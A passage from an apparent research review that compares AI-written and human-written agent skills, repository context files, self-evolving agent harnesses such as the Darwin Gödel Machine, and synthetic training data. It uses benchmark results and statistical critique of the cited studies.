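The reruns also allow a rough estimate of SkillPlumber's pass rate on all 87 tasks. In five further runs, the starting skill solved 31.2 tasks on average. About 7.0 of those were among the 52 initial failures, which leaves 24.2 among the others, where SkillPlumber made no changes. The estimate is therefore

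$$\frac{22.0 + 24.2}{87} \approx 53\%,$$

compared with 36% for the starting skill and 68% if every task solved at any point counts. Li and colleagues measured 66.5% for curated skills with GPT-5.5 in Codex, also on 87 tasks. This suggests that the evolved skills would lose to curated ones in a fair test. It is weak evidence, though, because the two teams may have used different settings or versions of the tasks.

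Tan and colleagues warn about that kind of comparison. CoEvoSkills was tested on 85 tasks and SkillRevise on 86, and only 79 of those 86 are in the current set of 87. The instructions, skills or software environment of some shared tasks have also changed. A pass rate from one paper is comparable with a curated score from another only if both used the same version of the tasks.

### What checking each edit adds

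A check helps most when it also explains the failure. Without the surrogate verifier, the CoEvoSkills generator could still test its skill against the real verifier up to five times, but the result was only pass or fail. It scored 41.1%, no better than an agent that only read the background documents. The full method's 30-point lead is too large to dismiss as noise, even though each figure comes from one run. SkillPlumber's instruction labels also helped, by 5.0 tasks per rerun (95% interval 0.3 to 9.7).

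A model's own tests aren't enough without a real verifier. In the CoEvoSkills study, using skills that Claude had tested and revised by itself with skill-creator scored only 3.5 points higher than using no skill. A similar procedure in the Skill∞ study gained 2.5 points. In the orbital-period task, the surrogate verifier had no information about how much precision the real tests required.

Piao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not reliably predict the effect of an edit to a skill from the edit's text. Across 45 edits, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real changes on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on the clinical and bioinformatics tasks. It was much better at comparing finished skills, and agreed with the test results about which was better in 108 of 126 pairs. By contrast, the judge in Huang and colleagues' study did no better than chance until it received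 criteria based on earlier results. Piao and colleagues gave their judge explicit criteria from the start, including whether a skill avoids details of specific tasks.

Even a check on separate validation tasks can let a bad skill through. SkillOpt's final skill for the clinical and bioinformatics tasks scored 25% on the validation set, where the agent scored 45% with no skill. The method apparently compared each version only with its own earlier versions, so adding "no skill" to the options would have prevented the loss. The validation set had only 20 tasks, which means that one lucky pass adds 5 points and can be enough for a useless edit to survive. GSO guards against this by counting each newly broken task twice. It accepts an edit only if

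$$|R| - 2|B| > 0,$$

where R is the set of validation tasks that the edit fixes and B is the set that it breaks.

### The cost of a refined skill

Skill∞ used an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens to refine the skill for one task. About 94% of the input was text that the system had already processed and stored, which providers usually charge less for. Creating a skill with skill-creator took about a third as much input. Revising the meta-skill cost about as much as refining eleven skills, but Skill∞ had to do this only once for all 83 tasks.

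SkillPlumber used 517 million tokens on 52 SkillsBench tasks that had initially failed, or about 10 million per task, including the runs that tested each revision. It solved 24 of them, so it used 21.5 million tokens per solved task, compared with 15.4 million for CoEvoSkills. On software engineering tasks, SkillPlumber used 47.1 million tokens per solved task. Because refining a skill uses so many tokens, it makes most sense for a task that comes up often. None of these papers reports how many hours people spent on the curated skills, so we can't tell whether skills are cheaper to produce with people or AI.

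## Do AI-written project instructions help coding agents?

Project instructions that a model writes in one pass don't seem to help coding agents complete more tasks, and they make each task about 20% more expensive. In the one large comparison with developers' own instructions, agents did about 4 percentage points better with the developers' version. That difference is uncertain because it comes from only 12 repositories and each agent attempted each task once.

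### What a context file contains and who writes it

Unlike a skill, a context file covers a whole repository and is always in the agent's context. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a repository with both, where agents always start with AGENTS.md and open any of 11 skills when a task requires one. Tests of context files therefore have much less of a problem with agents not reading the text than tests of skills do. But a context file takes up context even on unrelated tasks.

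*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. The most common topics were how to run tests (75.9% of files), implementation details (70.8%) and the structure of the software (68.1%). Only 14.8% covered security. One Python library's file has 21 lines, while another project's has 329 lines in 74 sections.

Many harnesses have a command, usually /init, that gives the agent a stored prompt to study the repository and write a context file. Codex and Qwen Code (a harness from Alibaba) prompt the agent for an overview of the code. Claude Code prompts it for a high-level overview only, with an instruction not to list things an agent could easily discover.

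Developers often edit AI-drafted context files, so some files are partly AI-written and partly human-written. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found context files in 26.3% of them. Of those, 15.8% had text typical of an /init command, and developers had later edited 82.4% of that group. About a third of the repositories with context files had some trace of a generator, another tool, shared text or an AI-marked first commit. The real share of AI-drafted files could be higher, because some tools leave no trace, whereas Claude Code's /init command leaves a recognisable first line.

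### No file, an AI-written file or the developers' file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models under three conditions: no context file in the repository, a context file that the agent wrote using its harness's recommended command, and the context file that the project's developers had committed. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed every test.

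Gloaguen and colleagues tested the first two conditions on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories. None of those repositories had a context file written by its developers, so the team built CTXBench to test the third condition. It has 138 tasks, made up of bug fixes and new features from 12 less popular Python repositories.

| Model and harness | SWE-bench Lite: no file | SWE-bench Lite: AI-written | CTXBench: no file | CTXBench: AI-written | CTXBench: developers' |
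|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini, Codex | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

AI-written files lowered the average by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 1.8 points on CTXBench. Both drops could be due to chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the files had no effect). The loss on CTXBench came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Mini, and without Sonnet the average would have risen by 0.2 points. Developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

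The only significant difference in success was that agents scored 4.2 points higher with the developers' files than with the AI-written ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as 7%, the relative difference (4.2 / 57.8).

The 4.2-point lead is 23 extra successes in 552 attempts. The p-value corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8 points, so the true advantage could be tiny or fairly large. This comparison was also one of four, and the usual correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

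Each agent attempted each task only once, so nobody knows how many of those 23 successes would recur. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for three of the four models, but results can still vary between runs at that setting. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) ran one model four times at temperature zero on the same 500 tasks without any guidance, and its score ranged from 22.8% to 27.8%.

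The comparison also covers the context files of only 12 projects, a limitation that repeated runs would not fix. One unusually good or bad file could affect the results on a dozen tasks. People may not have written all 12 developer files, but they probably wrote or at least edited them, because an AI-text detector rated these files as much less likely to be AI-generated than the agents' files. As with skills, the AI-written version was an unrevised draft, while the developers could have improved theirs over months of use.

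The effect on cost is much clearer. AI-written files added 2.5 steps per task and raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite, and added 3.9 steps and 23% on CTXBench. Developers' files added 3.3 steps and 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CTXBench, for example, the average task cost $1.15 with no file, $1.33 with an AI-written file and $1.30 with the developers' file.

### Why the AI-written files added so little

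Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the files but learn little from them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a context file also ran more tests, searched more files and, with the two GPT models, used more reasoning tokens. This extra work explains the higher cost. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found less consistent compliance in real projects, where agents followed instructions more often than not but never followed some of them.

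Overviews of the code didn't help agents find the files they needed to change. Nearly all the context files written by three of the models included one, but agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as without a context file. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

The likely reason is that an agent writing a context file can only use what is in the repository, which the agent doing the task can also read. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had the agents write their files and then deleted the rest of the documentation, including example code. They left out Claude Code because of the cost. With the other documentation gone, AI-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

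That reversal fits the explanation, but the comparison between AI-written and developer-written files is unfair. The AI-written files were based on the documentation before it was removed, so they may have preserved parts of it. Developers wrote theirs to accompany the documentation, so they had less reason to repeat it. The result is most relevant to projects with little documentation, where a generated summary may be useful.

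Using better models or different prompts to write the files didn't consistently help. When GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files written by stronger models, their scores rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but fell by 3% on CTXBench. No prompt was consistently best. Removing the section on testing from the AI-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, without significantly changing its success rate.

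Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, also found that adding more kinds of content to AGENTS.md files did not reliably help. They had models write these files for five small Python libraries, then had agents rebuild each library from its file alone. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. But rebuilding a library from one file is an unusual task, and the study had no human-written files for comparison.

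Success rates may also understate what context files are worth. Developers often use them to set conventions that the tests don't check, such as the format of commit messages. CTXBench's task descriptions, which a model wrote, are also unusually complete. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, success rose by about 15 points, so agents on CTXBench may have needed a context file less than they would in ordinary work.

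### A smaller study with repeated runs

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on tasks from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no context file, with the repository's own AGENTS.md always in context, or with wiki pages they could open when needed. Codex attempted 17 tasks and Claude Code attempted 15 of them, each three times per condition, for 288 runs in total.

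| Condition | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Repository's own AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

AGENTS.md gave Claude Code one more success in 45 runs and Codex one fewer in 51. The study doesn't directly compare human and AI authors. Its closest comparison is between AGENTS.md and the wiki, which was automatically generated for two of the repositories. Those two wikis were 10 and 18 times as long as the repositories' AGENTS.md files, but the extra text didn't improve results.

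Khatri estimates that any difference between conditions is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but warns that these bounds are only descriptive. Most tasks always passed or always failed, whatever the condition, so they showed no difference and made the estimate look more precise than it was. In Khatri's simulations, a study of 17 tasks would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

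To see why the files didn't help, Khatri examined near misses, in which the agent's code failed between one and four tests. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimization but introduced a bug. In another, it identified the relevant rule from the code but applied the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents failed because of implementation errors, not because they lacked knowledge of the repository. In a rerun of two near misses, Codex failed all 18 attempts. Claude Code failed one of the tasks every time and passed the other twice with no file, once with AGENTS.md and never with the wiki.

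This explanation is plausible for near misses, but it may not hold for other failures. An agent that doesn't know where to make a change would probably fail many tests, so selecting near misses leaves out the cases where a context file might help most. In one of Khatri's examples, the task required code that refreshes a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a developer could have put the preferred design in the context file.

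### Do these studies conflict?

The two studies don't conflict on correctness. Developers' files changed success by +2.4 points in Gloaguen and colleagues' study and by about +2 and −2 points in Khatri's, and all three differences could be due to chance. Khatri's study didn't compare developers' files with AI-written ones, and even if it had, the 4.2-point lead of developers' files would be far too small for it to rule out. The studies aren't fully independent, since both include tasks from opshin, a compiler project.

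Khatri found that the two agents had different borderline tasks, meaning tasks an agent passes on some runs and fails on others. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent. For example, Codex failed one task in all nine runs, while Claude Code passed it four times. Context files are most likely to change the result on borderline tasks, so the same set of tasks can show an effect for one agent and none for another.

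Khatri suggests that this could explain disagreements between earlier studies, but mistakenly describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as covering only Claude models. Three of its four models were from other families. Borderline tasks are more useful for explaining differences within that study, where AI-written files lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on CTXBench by 8.0 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 2.9. This difference might reflect different borderline tasks or chance.

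Studies disagree more sharply about cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. The file reduced median running time by 28.6% and median output tokens by 16.6%. But the median total token count rose by 1.3%, because agents read far more text than they write. They only used files that covered conventions, structure and a project description, and they didn't measure whether the code was correct. Their result shows that a suitable file can save time on small changes, but it doesn't overturn the finding of higher costs on CTXBench.

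A project instruction file might save time by telling agents which tests are slow. In Opshin, one of Khatri's repositories, AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The sample was only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, the warning is useful because an agent would otherwise have to sit through the tests to learn how long they take.

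### Instructions that a model tests and revises

AI-written instructions can help more if a model revises them after seeing where they fail. Shepard and Albrecht had the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write an instruction file for each of 12 repositories. The model then invented bug-fixing exercises, attempted them and edited the file to address the weaknesses, over three to five rounds. Across four trials on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved an average of 25.5% with no guidance, 28.3% with the starting files and 33.0% with the revised ones.

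Most of the gain came from producing more patches that the tests could evaluate. The agent did so on 56.2% of tasks with the revised file and 41.7% with none. Those patches were about equally likely to be correct in every condition. Shepard and Albrecht suggest that the revised files helped the agent find the right part of the code. If so, missing knowledge of the repository causes some failures, at least for a small model with a short context window.

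The method didn't work for a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 28.4% with no guidance and 27.0% with guidance it had written and revised itself. With Qwen's revised files, Nemotron's score fell to 13.2%, because it often wrote about what it would do instead of running commands. Shepard and Albrecht didn't test developer-written files, so Qwen's 7.5-point gain doesn't show that revised AI-written files would beat them.

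## Can AI-written agent programs beat those that people design?

AI-written agent programs have roughly matched strong human-designed ones in several tests. When they score higher, usually either the margin is small or the search that produced them had already used the test tasks. In the largest comparison on held-out tasks, the best AI-written program scored 46.3 out of 100 and a human-engineered one 47.5. The much bigger gains some papers report, such as a rise from 20% to 50%, are improvements over a deliberately simple starting program.

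### How the code around a model changes its score

A model can act only through its harness. If the editing tool can only replace whole files, the model must reproduce the entire file without a mistake to fix one line. If the harness stops at the first answer, the model can't correct an error that a test would have revealed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode.

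A model can rewrite a harness much as it evolves a skill, except that it edits code. After each edit, an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks in the new harness, and the system keeps or discards that version. The agent's model weights stay fixed throughout.

If M is the fixed model, x a task, τ the record of an attempt and r its score, the aim is to find

$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; \tau \sim p_M(H,x)}\, [\,r(\tau, x)\,].$$

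The average covers all tasks of the relevant kind, but the search can only estimate it from a sample. The harness that scores highest on that sample may fit those tasks unusually well, or may have scored well by chance.

### The first search over whole programs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced this kind of search when most methods let a model change only an agent's prompts. In the paper, a "meta agent" writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. It can see an archive of every earlier agent with its score, and it tries to write something new. If the code fails, the meta agent can repair it up to five times.

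In a test on grid puzzles, GPT-4 wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them. After 25 rounds, the best agents beat five human designs on 60 held-out puzzles. In other tests, the same method beat human designs by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4% in mathematics.

The human designs were general techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or combining several answers. Hu and colleagues rebuilt them in the same framework but did not tune them to each task for 25 rounds. The meta agent started with these designs in its archive, so it was building on human work. One of its early breakthroughs was to generate several answers, refine them and combine the best. That uses more model calls than a single line of reasoning, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

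### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Hu and colleagues' meta agent never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a coding agent edit its own code, including its editing tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. The DGM uses a benchmark score instead of a proof to judge changes.

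The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a failed task and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it does worse than its parent.

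The system chooses parents at random, with a weight for each agent i of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where α_i is its score as a fraction and n_i is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that scores 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047, so weak agents still have an occasional chance to lead somewhere useful.

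Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The scores below are on subsets of the benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
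| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference, because without it a bad edit stays in every later version. Self-modification mattered less. When the unchanged starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full run. The other 11 points may come from improved agents making better edits, but the full run also cost about $22,000, while the run without self-modification cost $10,000.

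Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM's agent with a human-designed program, OpenHands, then the best open-source entry on SWE-bench whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, two more tasks than the DGM's agent. The DGM's search had selected that agent partly for its score on those tasks. The comparison doesn't control for how much OpenHands' developers had tuned their program to SWE-bench.

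The DGM's agent clearly beat Aider, a popular human-written coding agent, on Polyglot. The DGM agent's score fell from 38.0% on the subset to 30.7% on the full benchmark, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say Aider was developed against Polyglot for over a year. But according to the announcement they cite, Polyglot's leaderboard was new in December 2024, only about four months before their comparison, so Aider's developers had less time to tune it for the benchmark than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

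The agents improved partly through better program logic, gaining tools to view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text. But they also gained extra attempts. One change to the program makes the agent start again if it has edited nothing or only test files, up to three attempts in all. Another makes it produce several solutions and has a model pick the best. None of the baselines gave the starting agent the same number of attempts, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better logic.

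Results with other models were mixed. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised o3-mini's score on that benchmark from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. This second result is very weak evidence that the improvements work across models, though Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that they do. When the agents were tested on the other benchmark, the SWE-bench agent did well on Polyglot (28.9%, against 14.2% for the starting agent), but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

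The 59.5% score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the headline 50.0%. Later systems have also changed the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Stronger human baselines in 2026

Meta-Harness, a system by Lee and colleagues, uses Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write new harnesses. It gives the model every earlier version's code, scores and full records, which can reach 10 million tokens for a single evaluation. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

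On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two human-written harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting harness passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% for ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the AI-written harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for Goose, the best human-written harness on the leaderboard.

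The lead over Terminus-KIRA is about one and a half tasks out of 89, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues checked the code for details of specific tasks, but that can't rule out subtler overfitting. They point out that human teams also tune their harnesses to this benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer, though nobody equalised the effort spent on tuning. Because of this tuning, neither score shows how well the harness would do on new tasks.

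Their other two experiments did use held-out tests. In text classification, the search produced a harness that averaged 48.6% on three datasets, against 40.9% for ACE, the best human-designed method, while adding less than a quarter as much context. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 (73.1% against 70.2%).

In the other experiment, the harness chose solved problems to show a model before the model attempted olympiad mathematics. Across five models, four of which the search hadn't used, Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over showing no solved problems. Standard search methods also helped, and the AI-written harness beat the best of them by only 0.7 points (38.8% against 38.1%).

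*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Nine models each improved the same minimal harness, using 160 practice tasks. The finished harnesses then ran one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 448 held-out tasks. The overall score is the average over five source benchmarks: two for web search and hard questions, two for office work and one for general agent tasks.

| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
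|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Human-engineered | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Written by GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Written by Gemma-4-31B (lowest of nine) | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

The 1.2-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's harness and the human-engineered one could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is over 3 points if results vary between tasks as much as in earlier calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol's win on general tasks amounts to two tasks out of 64. About 13 of the 16.6 points it gained overall came from search, where the starting harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer. Models that build web navigation for such a harness are mostly adding features that human-written harnesses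 already have.

The choice of tasks may have favoured AI authors. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, which they measured using 12 harnesses written by four models. Three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, later took the top three places. On the other hand, the limits on rounds, time and steps applied only to the models, so the human engineers may have put in more work.

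Huang and colleagues also found that models often made their best changes early and then damaged the harness in later rounds. The finished harnesses also improved the scores of Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models other than the one used in the search.

### More attempts or better code?

A search over harnesses attempts the same tasks many times, and some tasks will pass on a later attempt even if the code hasn't improved. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving every method five attempts per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, and averaged the results over three models and two runs.

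| Method | No test feedback | Test feedback, any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, each attempt builds on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

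Without test feedback, the model had to judge its own work, and the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. With feedback, five attempts during harness evolution solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the original harness. When Wang and colleagues counted only one attempt with the evolved harness, it scored 69.7%, just 2.1 points above the original. They report that the evolved harnesses generalised poorly to held-out tasks.

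This is good evidence that gains from repeated attempts can be mistaken for gains from better code, but it doesn't show that searching for harnesses is pointless. The search takes compute once, and a good harness can then serve thousands of tasks, whereas making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every task. Picking the attempt that passes also requires a verifier, which ordinary users often don't have. Wang and colleagues tested one method for five rounds, a much shorter search than Meta-Harness normally runs.

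As a control in text classification, Lee and colleagues compared their search with independent rewrites of the starting program, using the same number of evaluations. The best independent rewrite scored 44.2% and the best harness from the full search scored 56.7%, both on the tasks used for the search. When the model could see only code and scores, without records of the attempts, its best harness scored 41.3%. In this text classification test, studying past failures helped more than sampling many programs and keeping the highest-scoring one.

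Wang and colleagues found that harness search also did better on long games. With equal budgets, rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. They suggest that the method suits games because games give detailed feedback and require the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules. But a harness rewritten for one game is closer to a solution for that game than to a better general program.

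Other recent studies keep practice and test tasks separate. *Raven* (2026) relays results from a system called HarnessBank, in which evolved harnesses beat the initial one on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks. The model was Qwen3.6-27B throughout, and each task's score was the average of three attempts. This is evidence that the evolved harnesses improve on the starting program, but it isn't a comparison with the best program designed by people. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 SWE-bench tasks for the search and 450 for testing, with GPT-5.4 in every role, so any gain can't come from a stronger model.

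### When the model can't follow its harness

Harness self-evolution can also mean revising the instructions inside a harness. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised human-written skills without changing the agent's code. From 607 tasks, they selected 103 on which the skills helped stronger models much more than weak ones. On these tasks, the skills raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points but lowered the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, by 8.8. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the agent broke a requirement already in the skill.

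Yang and colleagues used these failures to write a guide to revising skills, with help from Claude Opus 5. Kimi-K3, a strong model, then followed the guide to revise each skill once. Three weak models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher with the revisions than with the human-written originals. When the weak models revised the skills themselves without seeing any failures, their average score fell from 29.4% to 27.1%.

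In a longer test, seven models each revised their own skills for five rounds, using records of their attempts and feedback from the verifier. Each round had only one run per task, but all seven models finished higher with the guide than without it, by 2.0 to 5.1 points.

The comparison with human-written skills is less reliable, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which those skills had done little to help weak models. They also built the guide from failures on the same 103 tasks, and in the five-round test they both revised and scored the skills on those tasks. Some failures remained even when the revised skill was correct. In one run, the agent fixed a script as instructed but didn't rerun it.

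## Can AI-generated training data replace human-written data?

AI-generated data can replace human-written data for some kinds of training, mainly where a reliable check removes the bad examples. It is also cheap enough that it can match or beat human data for the same money even when the check is fairly weak. In a test with equal spending on each, AI-generated examples of better and worse answers matched or beat human ones at every budget from $100 to $1,000. In programming and mathematics, training on problems a model invented for itself has worked about as well as training on human-curated problems, and sometimes better. However, people often supplied the code, tests or questions that the check relied on.

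### From seed examples to a trained model

Synthetic data are training examples that a model or another program generates. Most of the experiments below use them for post-training, the further training that turns a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) into a useful assistant or agent. A full comparison has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a starting point, such as a few example tasks, a document, a code repository or a rule for making puzzles.
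2. A model or program uses it to generate new tasks, answers or both.
3. A filter removes duplicates and anything that fails a check.
4. The researchers train a base model on what remains.
5. They train another copy of the same base model on human-written examples, equal in number or cost, and test both copies on held-out tasks.

In Self-Instruct (2022), an early pipeline for generating training data, a model expanded a set of seed tasks into many more instructions. An early comparison with human work, in 2023, tested the machine-made Unnatural Instructions against the human-curated Super-Natural Instructions. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on the machine-made data did about as well as models trained on a human-curated dataset of the same size, although the machine-made data was somewhat noisy.

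### What a filter can fix

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and gets 40% right. A checker then accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36% of all the answers because they are right and it recognises them (0.40 × 0.90), and another 3% by mistake (0.60 × 0.05). That makes 39% in total, and the share of those that are right is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.90}{0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.36}{0.39} \approx 92\%.$$

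A model trained on the filtered answers is exposed to far fewer mistakes than the model that generated them made, even if they are the same model. The filter adds information the model didn't have about which answers were right.

The result gets worse quickly with a weaker checker or harder questions. A checker that accepts half of the wrong answers keeps 66% of all answers, and only 55% of those are right. If the checker is as strict as before but the model gets just 5% of the questions right, the checker keeps about 9% of the answers, and just over half of those are wrong.

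Filtering also discards examples, so researchers have to generate more. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that matching the size of a human dataset on two grammar-labelling tasks often required generating 3 to 25 times as many examples, partly because the model kept producing similar sentences. The extra generation is usually worthwhile. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that synthetic questions and answers can substantially improve accuracy on reading comprehension when researchers filter them instead of using them all.

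### Coding tasks made by machine

Software is well suited to synthetic data because tests can filter out bad examples. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) deliberately broke working code in 128 Python repositories. Some bugs came from a model rewriting a function or undoing a change developers had made, and others came from fixed rules, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. The researchers kept a bug only if it made at least one of the repository's existing tests fail, and a model then wrote a bug report for it. Creating all 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours.

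The tasks come without worked solutions, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt a sample of them and kept the attempts that passed the tests. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 of these attempts raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% in the same harness. The gain isn't evidence of self-improvement because Qwen learned from a much stronger model, as happens when a strong model writes skills for a weak one.

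Smaller experiments in the same paper are more informative about authorship, because they kept the teacher fixed and changed only one part of the task. With 259 training examples each, a smaller Qwen model scored 7.7% after training on tasks with model-written bug reports and 7.8% with the original human text. The source of the bugs made more difference, as these results with 507 examples each show:

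| How the bug was made | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| A model undid a developer's earlier change | 9.2% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 8.8% |
| A fixed rule altered the code | 8.6% |
| A model added a bug on request | 5.7% |

The reported uncertainty on each score is between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the top three are effectively tied. A fixed rule, which takes almost no compute to run, did as well as a model. However, the student model solves fewer than one task in ten, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

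Keeping only successful attempts also tilts the data towards easy tasks. Claude solved 58.6% of the easy tasks and 17.0% of the hard ones, so equal numbers of each would yield over three times as many easy examples as hard ones. This may matter less than expected, because scores showed no clear trend when Yang and colleagues trained students on four sets of increasing difficulty (12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%).

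In a later comparison, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same student, a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, for three sets of coding tasks.

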